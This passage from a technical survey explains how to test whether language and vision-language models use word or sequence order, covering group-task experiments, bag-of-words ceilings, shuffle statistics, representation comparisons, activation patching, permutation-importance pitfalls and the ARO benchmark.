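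The pattern held across groups of very different sizes. The ranges below cover three training runs per group, with twice as much training for A₄ and SL(2,3).

| Group | Elements | f | 1/f | Exact accuracy of transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₃, all rearrangements of three objects | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.29–33.36% |
| A₄, even rearrangements of four objects | 12 | 4 | 25.00% | 25.00–25.01% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.50% | 12.45–12.49% |
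| S₄, all rearrangements of four objects | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.29–8.35% |
| A₅, even rearrangements of five objects | 60 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.68% |

Near the start of each sequence, though, the transformers could easily beat the ceiling. After five million training updates, one S₄ model was still at least 75% accurate at each of the first nine positions. The ceiling at the eighth position is about 11.6%, so the model must have used order there. At later positions, its accuracy fell back to about 8.3%. One network can therefore track order accurately for a few steps and barely use it afterwards.

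A score at the ceiling doesn't show that a model ignores order, because the model might react to order in ways that don't help. The prefix-reordering test described earlier checks for such reactions. Zhang and Li applied it to 28 runs on seven groups and found that, past the stretch each model tracked exactly, shuffling the preceding elements barely changed the output.

Linear probes on the last layer of the A₄ models supported the same conclusion. They identified the coset more than 99.9% of the time, but the member within it only 24.85% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. However, a linear probe can miss information. In an example from Zhang and Li, a model had learned a property, but a linear probe identified it only 51.1% of the time, barely above chance, because the model represented it as a product of two other properties.

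Zhang and Li also caution that the reordering test does not prove that a model ignores order completely. The test samples only some orderings of some sequences, so a model could still respond to order in rare cases.

Some models reach a plateau of this kind even though they use order. One transformer had a different architecture and training procedure, and its inputs were only odd permutations of four objects. It sorted the 24 possible products into six order-dependent classes of four. When it had the right class, it picked the exact element 25.0% of the time, just like the A₄ model. In three runs that had learned order-dependent classes like these, reordering the inputs changed the predicted class distributions by 0.24 to 0.54 bits. Accuracy within a class would not have distinguished these models from one that ignores order.

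### Recurrent networks go further

Zhang and Li repeated the task with LSTMs and GRUs, two recurrent networks that use gates to control what their running state keeps. They matched the parameter counts to those of the transformers. All 36 runs, on A₄, S₄ and the eight symmetries of a square, eventually tracked the exact product, though most of the LSTMs first passed briefly through the 1/f level.

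The contrast is largest on A₅. Its commutator subgroup is the whole group, so for a long sequence the bag gives almost no information about the product. The transformers stayed at chance, which is 1 in 60. Six recurrent networks reached about 1 in 3 and then about 99% or more, although one later fell below that level.

At the 1 in 3 stage, the networks' predictions placed two of the five objects correctly and left the other three undecided. Three objects can fill the remaining places in six ways, but only three of these give an even permutation of all five, so the chance of picking the right one is one in three. The positions of the two known objects are easy to update one step at a time. For example, if an object is in place 2 and the next step moves whatever is there to place 5, the object is now in place 5. These positions can't be worked out from a bag of moves, because where an object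 ends up depends on the order of the moves.

Architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model uses order. Three GRUs trained with a higher learning rate were still at about 3.5% on A₅ after 40,000 updates. Transformers did learn order on another task, in which each input was a, b or one of their inverses. Part of the answer was a total that grows, at each b, by the number of a's so far, so four a's followed by four b's give 16, while four b's followed by four a's give 0. Three transformers got the full answer right about 98% of the time. The choice of inputs and training settings evidently matters a great deal, and Zhang and Li leave open why training often produces a solution that ignores order.

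### Estimating the ceiling for text

For ordinary text, nobody knows P(y | M), and counting can't estimate it well because nearly every bag of 20 words occurs only once in a dataset. The most common answer for that bag is then always the one observed, so the estimated ceiling is 100%. A better approach is to build the strongest possible predictor that receives only the bag. Apart from luck, its score on new data can't exceed the ceiling, so the score is a lower bound on the ceiling.

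Malkin and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*. They gave the smallest GPT-2 model 50 tokens of context, but treated the order of the last n as unknown. For n = 7 there are 5,040 possible orders. They used GPT-2 to calculate how probable each order π was, given the bag B and the earlier context C, and then averaged its predictions for the next word w with those probabilities as weights:

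P(w | C, B) = Σ_π P(π | C, B) · P(w | π, C, B)

GPT-2 is sensitive to order, but the procedure sums over every order of the last seven tokens, so its result doesn't depend on their order.

It predicted the next token correctly 36.3% of the time, compared with 38.1% when GPT-2 saw the true order. The true order was the most probable of the 5,040 in 83% of cases. When the researchers gave all orders equal weight, accuracy dropped to 14.3%. So GPT-2 predicts badly from improbable orders, even though the bag contains nearly all the information needed to predict the next token. GPT-2's accuracy with the true order is at most 1.8 points above the ceiling in this test.

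Accuracy understates the effect of not knowing the order. Perplexity, the measure of prediction error used earlier, rose from 30.1 to 35.1, so GPT-2's probabilities became noticeably worse. The test text also came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, which may have made the original orders easier to recover.

A whole sentence usually has too many possible orders to try them all, so Malkin and colleagues started from a random order, repeatedly cut the sentence into pieces and rearranged them, and kept a new order if GPT-2 assigned it a higher probability. They then passed the result to BERT classifiers trained on ordinary sentences from GLUE. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 83.7% with the original order, 65.5% with a random order and 79.4% with the inferred order. The order gap was therefore about 18 points, but at most about 4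 of those points required information missing from the bag. When the task was to judge whether a review is positive or negative, the three scores were 91.9%, 80.7% and 86.0%.

Order mattered more for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, as one would expect. The Matthews correlation fell from 0.58 to zero with random order and recovered only to 0.39 with inferred order. Even 0.39 is surprisingly high without access to the original word order, which suggests that word choice alone is often enough to identify an ungrammatical sentence.

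Recovering the order gets harder as sentences get longer. On Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of overlap with the original wording, fell from 77 for sentences of five to nine words to 31 for those of 40 to 49. Some errors also changed the meaning. A sentence about an essay by Mao that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin became one about an essay by Marx and Lenin that furthered a thesis of Mao. The lower bound is therefore probably loosest for long sentences, where a better search or language model might recover more. The results also cover only English, and languages with freer word order may allow many more plausible arrangements.

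### Order-free baselines

A simpler way to estimate the ceiling is to take a baseline model built to ignore order and train it on the same data. A common design applies the same small network to each element and predicts the answer from the sum or average of the outputs. The baseline can also use counts of pieces in a board game or events in a business log.

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) used such a baseline to test whether order matters inside a language model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a question and a proposed answer, and recorded how each layer changed each token's vector. An LSTM read these changes in order, layer by layer and token by token, and predicted whether the answer was correct. The baseline, called Set MLP, received the same changes but processed each one separately and averaged the results. They trained both models on one question-answering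 dataset at a time and tested them on that dataset and eight others.

| Training dataset | LSTM, same dataset | Set MLP, same dataset | LSTM, other datasets | Set MLP, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 82.2% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 73.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 89.9% | 76.3% | 72.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 90.8% | 89.0% | 76.8% | 72.7% |

When the training dataset was ARC-Easy or OpenBookQA, order made little difference on that dataset, but the LSTM did about 4 points better on the other datasets. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies partly in the order of the changes, not only in which changes occurred. If they had tested only on the training dataset, they would have found almost no sign of this in two of the three cases.

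The 13.5-point advantage on ARC-Challenge is probably the weakest evidence for order, though it looks like the strongest. Set MLP was trained on this dataset, yet it scored lower on it than on the eight others, and lower than a plain linear probe on a single layer, which reached 75.3%. Set MLP seems more likely to have failed to learn the task than to have reached the limit of what a bag permits. Averaging also discards the number of items, so Set MLP receives slightly less information than the full bag contains. The bag contains internal changes of a language model that had already processed the words in order, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model could do with a bag of words.

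A weak baseline makes order look more important than it is. If a model scores S, the baseline scores B and the true ceiling is C, then

S − B = (S − C) + (C − B)

Of the gap S − B, only S − C requires order. The rest, C − B, arises because the baseline fails to extract all the information in the bag. Anyone who doesn't know C will attribute that part to order too.

This shortfall can be large. In one exploratory run, Zhang and Li trained an order-blind pooled network on a group task whose ceiling they could calculate, and it fell 0.255 short of that ceiling. If the ceiling had been unknown, an order-blind model that reached it would have appeared to gain about 25 points from order compared with this network. The run was small and they left it out of their main analysis, but it shows that a network built to ignore order can still use a bag of events poorly.

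Every order-free baseline gives a lower bound on how well a model could do without order, so researchers can train several and compare the model with the best of them on held-out data. One option is to train the original architecture on freshly shuffled inputs, which avoids comparing different architectures, such as an LSTM and an averaging network. Another is to train it on sorted inputs, as Liu and colleagues did in their routing study.

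## Measuring the effect of reordering on outputs and internal representations

Reordering the input can change a model's accuracy, its individual answers, the probabilities behind those answers, or only its internal activations. Some of these can change while others stay the same. For example, a shuffle may change many answers but leave the number of correct ones unchanged.

### Accuracy, answers and probabilities

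Let cᵢ be 1 if the model answers item i correctly in the original order and 0 if it doesn't, and let cᵢ′ be the same for the reordered version. The order gap over n items is the mean paired difference:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − cᵢ′)

*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) uses this definition to compare ordered and shuffled video frames. It notes that a small gap can hide changes in opposite directions on individual items.

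Suppose a model answers 200 questions, each in its original order and in a shuffled version. It gets 130 right in both versions, 42 wrong in both, 20 right only in the original order, and 8 right only when shuffled. Accuracy falls 6 points, from 75% to 69%, but 28 items (14%) change between right and wrong.

The paired differences are +1 for 20 items, −1 for 8 and 0 for the rest. Their variance is 28/200 − 0.06² = 0.1364, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.1364/200), or about 2.6 points. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 11.1 points. If we treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the interval would include zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for both cases and recommends reporting paired differences when comparing models.

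The answer-flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes, whether or not either is right. If 15 of the 42 items that were wrong in both versions got a different wrong answer, the flip rate would be 43/200, or 21.5%. With more than two versions of each item, we can count the pairs of versions whose answers differ. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) does this with four versions of each prompt, which make six pairs. It also notes that the rate depends on how the model's text is generated and how a program extracts the answer from it. If the model samples its answers at random, some will change even when the input doesn't, so experimenters need to run the original version twice and measure how often the answers differ.

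Flips don't register changes in confidence that leave the top answer in place. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does, because it compares the whole distributions p and q over answers:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p‖m) = Σ_y p(y) log₂[p(y)/m(y)]

Suppose a shuffle lowers the probability of "yes" on a yes-or-no question from 0.9 to 0.6. The answer stays the same, and the divergence is 0.091 bits. If the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the answer flips, but the divergence is only 0.007 bits. A flip rate can therefore exaggerate small changes near the decision boundary and miss larger ones elsewhere.

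The divergence is easy to calculate for multiple-choice questions but harder for free text, where there are too many possible answers to list. *Confidence Without Cause* mainly uses a simpler measure, the drop in the log-probability of the known correct answer.

### Repeated shuffles, p-values and clusters

Some shuffles happen to leave the important words in place, so a result based on one shuffle per item depends partly on luck. Averaging over K shuffles of each item reduces this noise. If s² is the variance due to differences between items and w² is the variance due to the choice of shuffle, the standard error of the gap is

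√[(s² + w²/K) / n]

If these two variances were equal in the example, using ten shuffles per item would reduce the standard error from 2.6 to 1.9 points. More shuffles could not bring it below about 1.8, so reducing it further would require more items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar distinction between noise from the choice of questions and noise from a model's varying answers. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it reports a standard error of about 4 points for a paired comparison, or 1 to 2 points after averaging repeated runs.

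Repeated shuffles also allow a permutation test. Researchers score the model on the original test set and on R shuffled copies, then count the copies, b, that score at least as high as the original. The p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1), so with 99 copies it can't be lower than 0.01. A low p-value shows that the model scores higher on the original order than on most random orders, but the model may still use order even if the p-value is high.

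With only one shuffle per item, we can look at the items that changed. If the original order had no advantage, each of the 28 changed items in the example would be equally likely to favor either order, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6% of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. For measures other than right or wrong, researchers can repeatedly flip the sign of each item's difference at random and see how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

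These calculations assume that the items are independent, which they often aren't. Sadhu and Cooper use 105 questions about 86 videos in their main test, and two questions about the same video may be easy or hard for the same reason. They therefore compute an interval with a bootstrap that repeatedly draws 86 videos at random with replacement and recalculates the gap from all the questions about those videos. Dawlah and colleagues likewise treat each family of four related sentences as one unit when resampling and when flipping signs.

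Suppose the 200 questions in the example came from 50 passages with four questions each, and the paired differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.5. The standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6, to 4.1 points, and the interval would run from about −2 to 14.

Several shuffles of one item also form a cluster, so ten shuffles of 200 items aren't 2,000 independent observations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests several paraphrases of each question, so it resamples whole questions. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as large as those that don't.

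An interval that includes zero isn't evidence that order is irrelevant. Sadhu and Cooper calculated 41 order gaps, and the median width of their intervals was 10.2 points. Even if centred on zero, an interval that wide would include gaps of 5 points in either direction. To show that order makes no meaningful difference, researchers have to decide in advance what range of gaps is negligible and then show that the whole interval lies within it.

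### Cosine similarity and pooling

The simplest way to compare the representations of two orders is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, point out that language models' vectors often lie in a narrow cone and that a few dimensions can dominate the cosine, so even unrelated words can have a high similarity. Denning and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each hidden unit by its mean and standard deviation over a large collection of text. A cosine of 0.9 is still hard to interpret without knowing the typical values for paraphrases and unrelated sentences.

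In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) shuffled texts in blocks of eight, four, two and one words, and measured the cosine similarity between the average vector of each shuffled text and that of the original. For T5, a language model whose encoder reads text in both directions, the similarity fell gradually from 0.906 with eight-word blocks to 0.729 with single words. For BERT, it fell from 0.890 to 0.724. These averages depend on order within short phrases as well as on the arrangement of longer pieces.

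Du and Ma also tested T5's token embeddings, the fixed vectors it assigns to tokens before attention. The cosine similarity between the average embeddings of the original and shuffled text was about 0.90 for every block size. If shuffling changed only the order, the average would stay the same and the cosine would be exactly 1. The lower value suggests that shuffling also changed the bag slightly, perhaps by changing how some words were split into tokens. This may also explain part of the initial drop in the other curves. The further fall from 0.906 to 0.729 is therefore better evidence that T5's representations depend on order than either value alone.

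The choice of pooling can reverse the conclusion. When Du and Ma compared only the first token's embedding instead of the average, similarity fell sharply because a shuffle usually puts a different word first. This measure makes the embeddings look highly sensitive to order, although each one depends only on its own token.

The averaged vectors of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, changed less than those of T5 and BERT. GPT-2 is still sensitive to word order, though the cosine of its averaged vectors barely shows it. Its predictions got much worse when Malkin and colleagues gave improbable word orders as much weight as likely ones.

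Compressing vectors before comparing them can also hide the effects of reordering. Du and Ma reduced T5's 512-dimensional vectors to the 32 directions along which they varied most. After a full shuffle, the cosine between original and shuffled averages was 0.966, compared with 0.777 without compression. Much of the difference between orders was therefore in directions with less variation, which this kind of compression discards.

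### Comparing whole geometries

Cosine similarity compares one sentence with its shuffled version. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares the distances among many sentences. For each pair of sentences i and j, it calculates a dissimilarity Dᵢⱼ, such as 1 minus the correlation between their vectors. It does this in two models, or in one model under two conditions, and then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists of dissimilarities:

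RSA(A, B) = ρ(Dᴬᵢⱼ, Dᴮᵢⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

Suppose model A puts three sentences at distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 from one another, and model B puts the same pairs at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Both models rank the pairs' distances in the same order, so the rank correlation used in representational similarity analysis (RSA) is 1, even if the models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions and can't be compared directly.

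Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and cosine similarity can disagree. If shuffling added the same vector to every sentence's representation, the cosine similarity between each sentence's original and shuffled representations could fall a lot. But the representations would keep the same arrangement relative to one another, so RSA would stay at 1 if each condition's vectors were first centred on their own average.

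In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare 16 language models. They generated 750 sentences and averaged each sentence's token vectors in the second-to-last layer. When both models in a pair received the original sentences, average RSA was 0.47. It fell only to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but to 0.22 when that model received the original words in random order. So how the models arrange these sentences relative to one another depends on much more than which words the sentences contain. However, the scrambled sentences also lost their punctuation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of word order.

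When one model received only the content words and negations in random order, the RSA score was 0.21, almost the same as for the full scrambled sentences. Words like "the" and "of" therefore added little to the match when the words were scrambled.

The effect of scrambling grew with depth. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals nearly as well as intact sentences did, and better than paraphrases did. Paraphrases became the closer match within the early layers, and the gap widened through the middle of the network. Researchers who examined only the first layer could easily conclude that the models represent little about a sentence beyond which words it contains.

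RSA can miss smaller changes in order. Wu and Khosla also gave one model "The president advised the doctor" and the other "The doctor advised the president". Swapping the roles in 750 such pairs barely changed RSA at any depth. Reversing the order of sentences in short stories also had little effect. Changes in negation, such as replacing "A person is riding the bicycle" with "Nobody is riding the bicycle", lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18, but they also change a word.

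The models may still distinguish the two sentences despite the null result for roles, because the analysis compares each sentence with every other sentence in the set except its own reversed version. The two sentences about the president and the doctor are probably about equally far from a sentence about football, so swapping the roles hardly affects the ranking. Measuring the distance between the two sentences in each pair is a more sensitive test.

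### Same words in different roles

Denning and colleagues made such direct comparisons and found, as reported earlier, that reversed sentences were closer to the originals than passive paraphrases were. The choice of token matters because, with a causal mask, the vector for "lawyer" in "The lawyer saved the author" can't contain information about whom the lawyer saved. They therefore used the vector at the final full stop for the three left-to-right models. For BERT, they used the vector of a special token that represents the whole sentence. Averaging over all tokens gave qualitatively similar results.

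Scott and colleagues measured how much a word's vector in Llama-3.2-3B changes when the sentence is reordered. For example, they compared the vector for "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with the vector for "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". For comparison, they did the same with words that have two meanings, such as "bank" in sentences about money and rivers. The table gives the median cosine distances.

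| Layers | Same word in reordered sentences | Same word with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| Middle | 0.223 | 0.546 |
| Late | 0.190 | 0.482 |

Reordering therefore moved a word's vector less than half as far as changing the word's meaning did. But the second "cat" comes later, follows different words and has a different role, and cosine distance doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the change.

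### Probes that read order

A probe can test for specific information about order, such as an item's position or who acted on whom, but it may learn to recognise the words instead. One safeguard is to include pairs such as "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer", and train the probe to predict whether the lawyer did the saving. Both sentences contain the same words but have opposite answers, so a probe that uses only which words are present can't score above 50% on such pairs. The same safeguard is useful when probing models trained on shuffled text.

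In active English sentences, the one who acts is normally named first, so a probe for roles could succeed by using position alone. Dawlah and colleagues separated role from position with families of four sentences. The target noun acts in two of them and is acted upon in the other two, and in each role it comes first once and second once. Averaging over the two positions cancels the effect of word order and leaves the effect of role. Averaging over the two roles would instead leave the effect of position.

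### Order memory in a novel

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) studied order over a much longer text. The researchers gave two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the whole of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* in one prompt, then showed them two 50-word passages and asked which had appeared earlier. They tested each pair with the answer labels both ways round so that a preference for one label would not affect the result. Accuracy was higher for passages further apart and reached at least 70% for the most distant ones.

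A model could answer such questions by using the plot, since a murder usually comes before its solution. To test this, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks to make four versions. The correct answer was now the passage that came first in the shuffled text. A model that tracks position should do about as well as before, while one that relies on the plot should do worse. This differs from most order tests, in which a model that relies on order should do worse after a shuffle.

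Accuracy was similar for the original and shuffled novels, with no statistically significant difference for either model, though this doesn't prove the accuracies were equal. Both models also still did better on passages that were further apart after shuffling. Together, these results are good evidence that the models didn't mainly depend on the plot. Using shuffled novels also reduces the concern that the models had memorised the book during training.

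Pink and colleagues then looked inside the models for information about the passages' positions. For each attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer), they averaged the vectors of each passage and found the direction along which these averages varied most. They did this with a document of 60,000 random nouns, which has no plot, and then tested whether the same direction also put passages from the shuffled novels and a transcript of the British Parliament in the right order. They measured this with Kendall's τ between the passages' true positions and their positions along the direction. When the models reread the passages in the question, one head in each model stood out on this measure.

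This result shows that information about order is present, but not that the models use it. To test whether they do, Pink and colleagues removed the signal while the model processed the two passages in the question, replacing the head's output x with x − (x·w)w, where w is the direction scaled to length 1. This lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%, to near chance. In the smaller model, removing the corresponding direction from any other head had no comparable effect, and strengthening the signal in the main head by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%. The smaller model therefore relied heavily on this one signal.

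### From a changed vector to a changed answer

A representation can change with order even if the model never uses the difference. Later layers may not use the change, or one part of the network may cancel what another part adds. Tao's language models, for example, gave the same answers when the rules were reordered, even though their representations separated the orders.

Conversely, a small change in a vector can greatly change the predictions derived from it. Scott and colleagues showed this with words that have two meanings. In GPT-2, the average cosine distance between the two vectors for the same word rose from 0.069 in early layers to 0.215 in middle layers, then fell to 0.167 in late layers. But the KL divergence between the predictions derived from those vectors, measured in one direction, rose throughout, from 2.1 to 10.7 and then to 16.5. So high cosine similarity between the vectors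 for two orders isn't evidence that the difference between them has become unimportant.

An unchanged average is even weaker evidence, because the model can still use differences between the individual vectors that averaging hides. The same caution applies to pooled embeddings of agent runs.

Exchanging activations between two orders can test whether a difference matters. This method is called activation patching. Researchers run the model on order A and order B, copy the activation at one layer and position from the first run into the second, and let the model finish. If S is some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of A's answer, the share of the difference that the copied activation transfers is

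(S_patched − S_B) / (S_A − S_B)

A value of 0 means the exchange had no effect, and 1 means it reproduced the output for order A. If the bags are identical and the exchanged position holds the same token in both runs, a substantial effect shows that the activation differs because of order and that the model uses that difference. If the tokens differ, the exchange may only transfer a different word.

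In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", followed by a question about one of the people. Zhou measured how a model's state at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. When the facts were in reverse order, the average change pointed in nearly the opposite direction, with cosines of −0.93 in a Qwen model, −0.82 in a Gemma model and −0.85 in a Llama model. This suggests that the state identifies the requested fact more by its place in the list than by the person's name.

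To test whether the models use this information, Zhou copied whole states between lists with different names and foods. Suppose a model is answering a question about the first fact in one list, and Zhou replaces its state with one from a question about the second fact in another list. If the state encodes the place, the model should answer with the second fact from its own list. With lists of four facts, the models gave the answer at the place indicated by the copied state in 80.9%, 72.0% and 51.3% of cases. When the copied state came from the same question the model was already answering, the models gave the answer at that other place in only 1.7%, 13.9% and 6.1% of cases. The models rarely gave the complete answer from the list that supplied the state, so the copying mainly transferred a place in the list and not the food itself.

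The choice of layer affects what such an exchange shows. In the last layers, the state may already contain the answer, so copying it transfers the answer without showing how the model used order to find it. Zhou found the effect in late-middle layers, while later states carried the content of the answer.

Researchers also need controls for the size of the intervention, because any large change to an activation can disturb the output. Zhou added the average change between two questions to the model's state instead of replacing the whole state. This produced the intended answer in 84.1%, 53.9% and 36.2% of cases, while random vectors of the same length did so in at most 0.01%. Dawlah and colleagues, however, found that pushing activations along a direction associated with roles changed what the models reported, but affected which noun they assigned to which role no more than equally strong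 control pushes did.

If an exchange has no effect, the model may still use order. Information about order may be spread over several positions or layers, so copying just one of them may not be enough.

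## When reordered inputs are unlike anything the model was trained on

Shuffling a sentence changes its order, but it also produces an off-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that was absent or very rare in the model's training data. Ordinary text contains almost no strings like "cheese the mouse the ate". The model's score may fall after a shuffle because the input is strange, or stay about the same because the model worked out the original order and used that.

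Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. On grammatical reviews, it only counts words like "delightful" and "dull". But nearly all the garbled text in its training data was spam labeled "negative", so it also learned to label garbled text negative. Shuffling "a delightful film with a clever ending" then changes its label from positive to negative, which is wrong. The classifier is order-sensitive by definition, because its output changed. But it doesn't use word order to judge reviews, since any two grammatical reviews with the same words get the same label.

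An experimenter can just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model uses only the bag of words when it also uses order. Suppose a language model reads "cheese the mouse the ate" and has to say who did the eating. If it infers that the sentence was probably "the mouse ate the cheese", it answers correctly and the shuffle appears to do no harm. Yet the same model might correctly answer "the cheese" when a cartoon script says "the cheese ate the mouse", which has the same words in a different order. Such repair is plausible because GPT-2's probabilities are often enough to recover a word order from the bag.

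### The same problem in tables

Statisticians know this problem from permutation importance, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 to measure how much a trained model relies on one column of a table. The method shuffles the values of column j among the rows, leaves the other columns alone, and records how much the prediction error grows:

VIⱼ = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Here xᵢ is a row, xᵢ′ is the same row with a shuffled value in column j, yᵢ is the correct answer and L is the loss.

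Hooker and Mentch argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) that shuffling a column gives misleading results when columns depend on each other. If a table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model has no data on pregnant men, so its predictions for them show only how it extrapolates. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou published a later version in 2021 as *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

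To show the effect, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten columns plus a little noise. The first five columns had the same weight. When all columns were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them correctly. When the first two columns had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a column with a larger weight. Linear regression still ranked all the columns correctly.

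As a simpler case, suppose only x₁ affects the outcome, but x₂ is usually close to x₁. Shuffling x₂ can pair a small x₁ with a large x₂, a combination that hardly occurs in the data. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in a box. Some boxes that cover the unusual combination contain only rows where both values are large, so those trees predict a large outcome although x₁ is small. The forest's error grows, so x₂ looks important although it has no effect. Neural networks fail less predictably. In this setting, 100 networks trained on similar data disagreed much more about such combinations than about ordinary ones.

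The distortion occurs only when the model is flexible and the columns depend on each other. Both conditions hold for language models, because the models are very flexible and the words in a sentence depend strongly on their neighbours.

### Restricting the permutation

One remedy is to retrain the model after removing or shuffling the column. Another is to draw new values that fit the other columns in the same row. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, these methods ranked the columns in much the same way. In real data on bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when the model was retrained on the shuffled column.

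*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways to avoid impossible rows without retraining the model. The first converts each column to a bell-shaped scale by matching ranks, predicts one column from the others, and shuffles only the prediction errors. It then adds the shuffled errors back to the predictions and converts the result to the original scale. If a normal distribution describes the dependence between the converted columns, the new rows provably follow the same distribution as the real ones. The second uses the same bell-shaped scale to generate "knockoffs", which are artificial copies of the columns with the same dependence structure. The third moves each value only to the edges of a narrow interval around it and measures how the prediction changes.

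In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the first two methods came close to the correct values for linear regression and neural networks, with more variation for random forests. The interval method did worse. One of its two measures was far from the correct values, and the other treated the correlated columns as independent.

Restricting the permutation greatly changed the results for a regression on Boston house values that included products of pairs of columns. Ordinary permutation gave the column for land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. Shuffling prediction errors reduced the importance to 0.72, while knockoffs reduced it only to 54. The large difference between the two remedies suggests that neither can be relied on without checking. The random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

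The correct importance of a column also depends on what we want to measure. With a correlation of 0.9, the first two columns in the simulation have a correct conditional importance of only 0.033 each, because each adds little once we know the other. The other three columns with the same weight have 0.176. If we instead want to know how strongly the formula depends on each column, all five should get equal values. Ranking the correlated columns above the other three is wrong in either case.

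### What carries over to sequences

The central argument also applies to sequences, because a shuffle creates combinations of words and positions that the training data didn't cover, and a flexible model's output may then depend on how it extrapolates. The distinction between the two kinds of importance applies as well, since a model may depend strongly on order even if order adds little information beyond the bag of events.

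Shuffling a sentence differs from permuting a column, though. Permuting a column moves values between rows and keeps the column's distribution. Shuffling a sentence moves words within one row, so it keeps the bag of words but can put a full stop first. Methods based on a bell-shaped scale don't transfer directly either, because words have no natural ranking and sentences differ in length.

To keep reordered inputs natural, a test could draw each new order from those that actually occur with the same bag, in proportion to how common they are. With "lawyer", "saved" and "author", this would often swap the two people. But with "chef", "chopped" and "onion", it would nearly always return the original sentence, so the test would reveal almost nothing about how the model processes sentences of this kind.

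### The dispute over vision–language models

The best-known dispute about reorderings unlike the training data concerns models that match images with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses separate encoders to turn images and captions into vectors. Training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP and three other models on more than 50,000 items. Two tasks in their benchmark, ARO, offer a correct caption and a swapped one. The relation task includes "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", while the attribute task swaps adjectives between phrases such as "crouched cat" and "open door". Two order tasks, built from the COCO and Flickr30k image collections, offer the original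 caption and four reordered versions. One shuffles only nouns and adjectives, one shuffles all the other words, one reorders groups of three words, and one shuffles the words within such groups.

Most models did poorly on relations, and some also did poorly on order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then shuffled the captions in ordinary retrieval tests, where a model picks the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, from many. Most models lost little accuracy. Few captions in these collections contain the same words in different arrangements, so a model can usually find the match from the words alone. Training on similar data therefore does little to make a model learn order.

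NegCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further using captions with swapped words as wrong answers, with similar images added to make the task harder. It scored 86% on the COCO word-order test, compared with 46% for CLIP, and 81% on the relations test, compared with 63%.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, questioned what these scores measured. They gave GPT-2 the captions without the images and picked the caption to which it assigned the highest probability. The table shows their results. Those for BLIP and FLAVA use each model's output for whether an image and a text match.

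| Model | COCO order | Flickr30k order | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| CLIP | 47.7% | 59.1% | 61.4% | 59.8% |
| BLIP | 20.8% | 25.0% | 88.6% | 53.4% |
| FLAVA | 4.8% | 13.2% | 68.8% | 23.7% |
| GPT-2, without images | 95.3% | 96.3% | 76.6% | 85.1% |

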